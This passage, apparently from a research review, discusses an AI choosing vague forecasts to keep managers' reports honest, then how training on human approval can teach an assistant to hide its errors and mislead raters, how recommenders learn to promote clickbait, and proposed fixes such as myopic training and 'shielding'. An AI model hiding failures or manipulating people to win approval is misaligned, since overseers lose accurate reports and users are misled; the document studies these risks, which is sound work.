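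When both know that θ is 1.3, a moderate manager's target is 0.3. An honest report shifts the colleague's adjustment by only 0.06, while a claim to be intense shifts it by 0.46, which is closer to the target. The manager therefore exaggerates, and the colleague stops believing such reports. When they know only that θ averages 1.2, the moderate manager's target is 0.2 and the possible shifts are 0.04 and 0.44, so the honest report comes closer. If θ is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3, the AI can keep both managers honest by not revealing which it is.

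Sinchaisri and Wang find that the firm can gain from a vaguer forecast when coordination matters little. When coordination matters a lot, the firm prefers to reveal the whole forecast and have managers report only local conditions, because managers who know each other's private wishes accommodate them at the firm's expense. The AI can also wait to release the forecast until the managers have reported, which sometimes keeps their reports about local conditions honest when an earlier release would not.

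In this model, the managers know the AI's policy and reason correctly, so the influence is neither covert nor based on misjudged odds. Yet when coordination matters little, the firm's best policy can leave both managers worse off on average than if they had talked directly without the forecast. If the firm needs their consent, its best policy may be even vaguer, because vagueness keeps reports about preferences honest in more situations, and the managers value those reports more than the firm does. The theory shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are in real teams.

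### How feedback can teach an AI to mislead

A developer can create a conflict of objectives without meaning to. Suppose an assistant's repairs work 60 percent of the time, and a human rater approves any repair that shows no error message. An assistant that displays its errors gets approval for 60 percent of its repairs, while one that hides them gets approval for all of them. Because the assistant's reward depends on what the rater sees, training on approval rewards hiding errors, even though the developer wants working repairs.

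Emmons and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Lang and colleagues that when people see only part of what happened, training on their feedback can lead an AI to make its performance look better than it is. They also cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, which provide evidence that optimizing for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. These experiments show that the problem can arise in practice, but they don't measure how often it occurs in current models.

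Carroll and colleagues describe recommendation systems that get their feedback from clicks and viewing time rather than from raters. Platforms have had to explicitly lower the ranking of angry posts and clickbait, which is consistent with their systems having learned to promote them, though users and publishers also contribute to their spread. Systems that optimize over longer periods might reduce clickbait but have more opportunity to influence people gradually, which would be harder to detect. Language models can also learn manipulative behavior by imitating their training text, even without any incentive to manipulate.

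One proposed remedy is to train the AI as if its actions couldn't affect the person's decision. Sahbane and colleagues tested this in the war game, where the signaler learned to retreat honestly when it was weak. In a second game they tested, a sender sees a number from 0 to 2 and a target has to guess it. The sender benefits from a correct guess nine times out of ten, and gains more from a particular wrong guess the rest of the time. When it was trained as if it couldn't influence the target, the sender learned nothing, because that influence was its only way to earn a reward. The AI that hides incompatible versions would have the same problem, because it would have no reason to hide those versions rather than any others.

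The alternative they tested, called shielding, starts with a policy known to be honest and accepts an improvement only if a check finds no deception. It produced the best honest policy in both games. But these games have only one round, the target's policy is fixed, and the program can check every possible case, which may be impractical in larger problems. The check also uses Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, so in the software example it could reject a helpful filter whenever the user thinks the list is complete.
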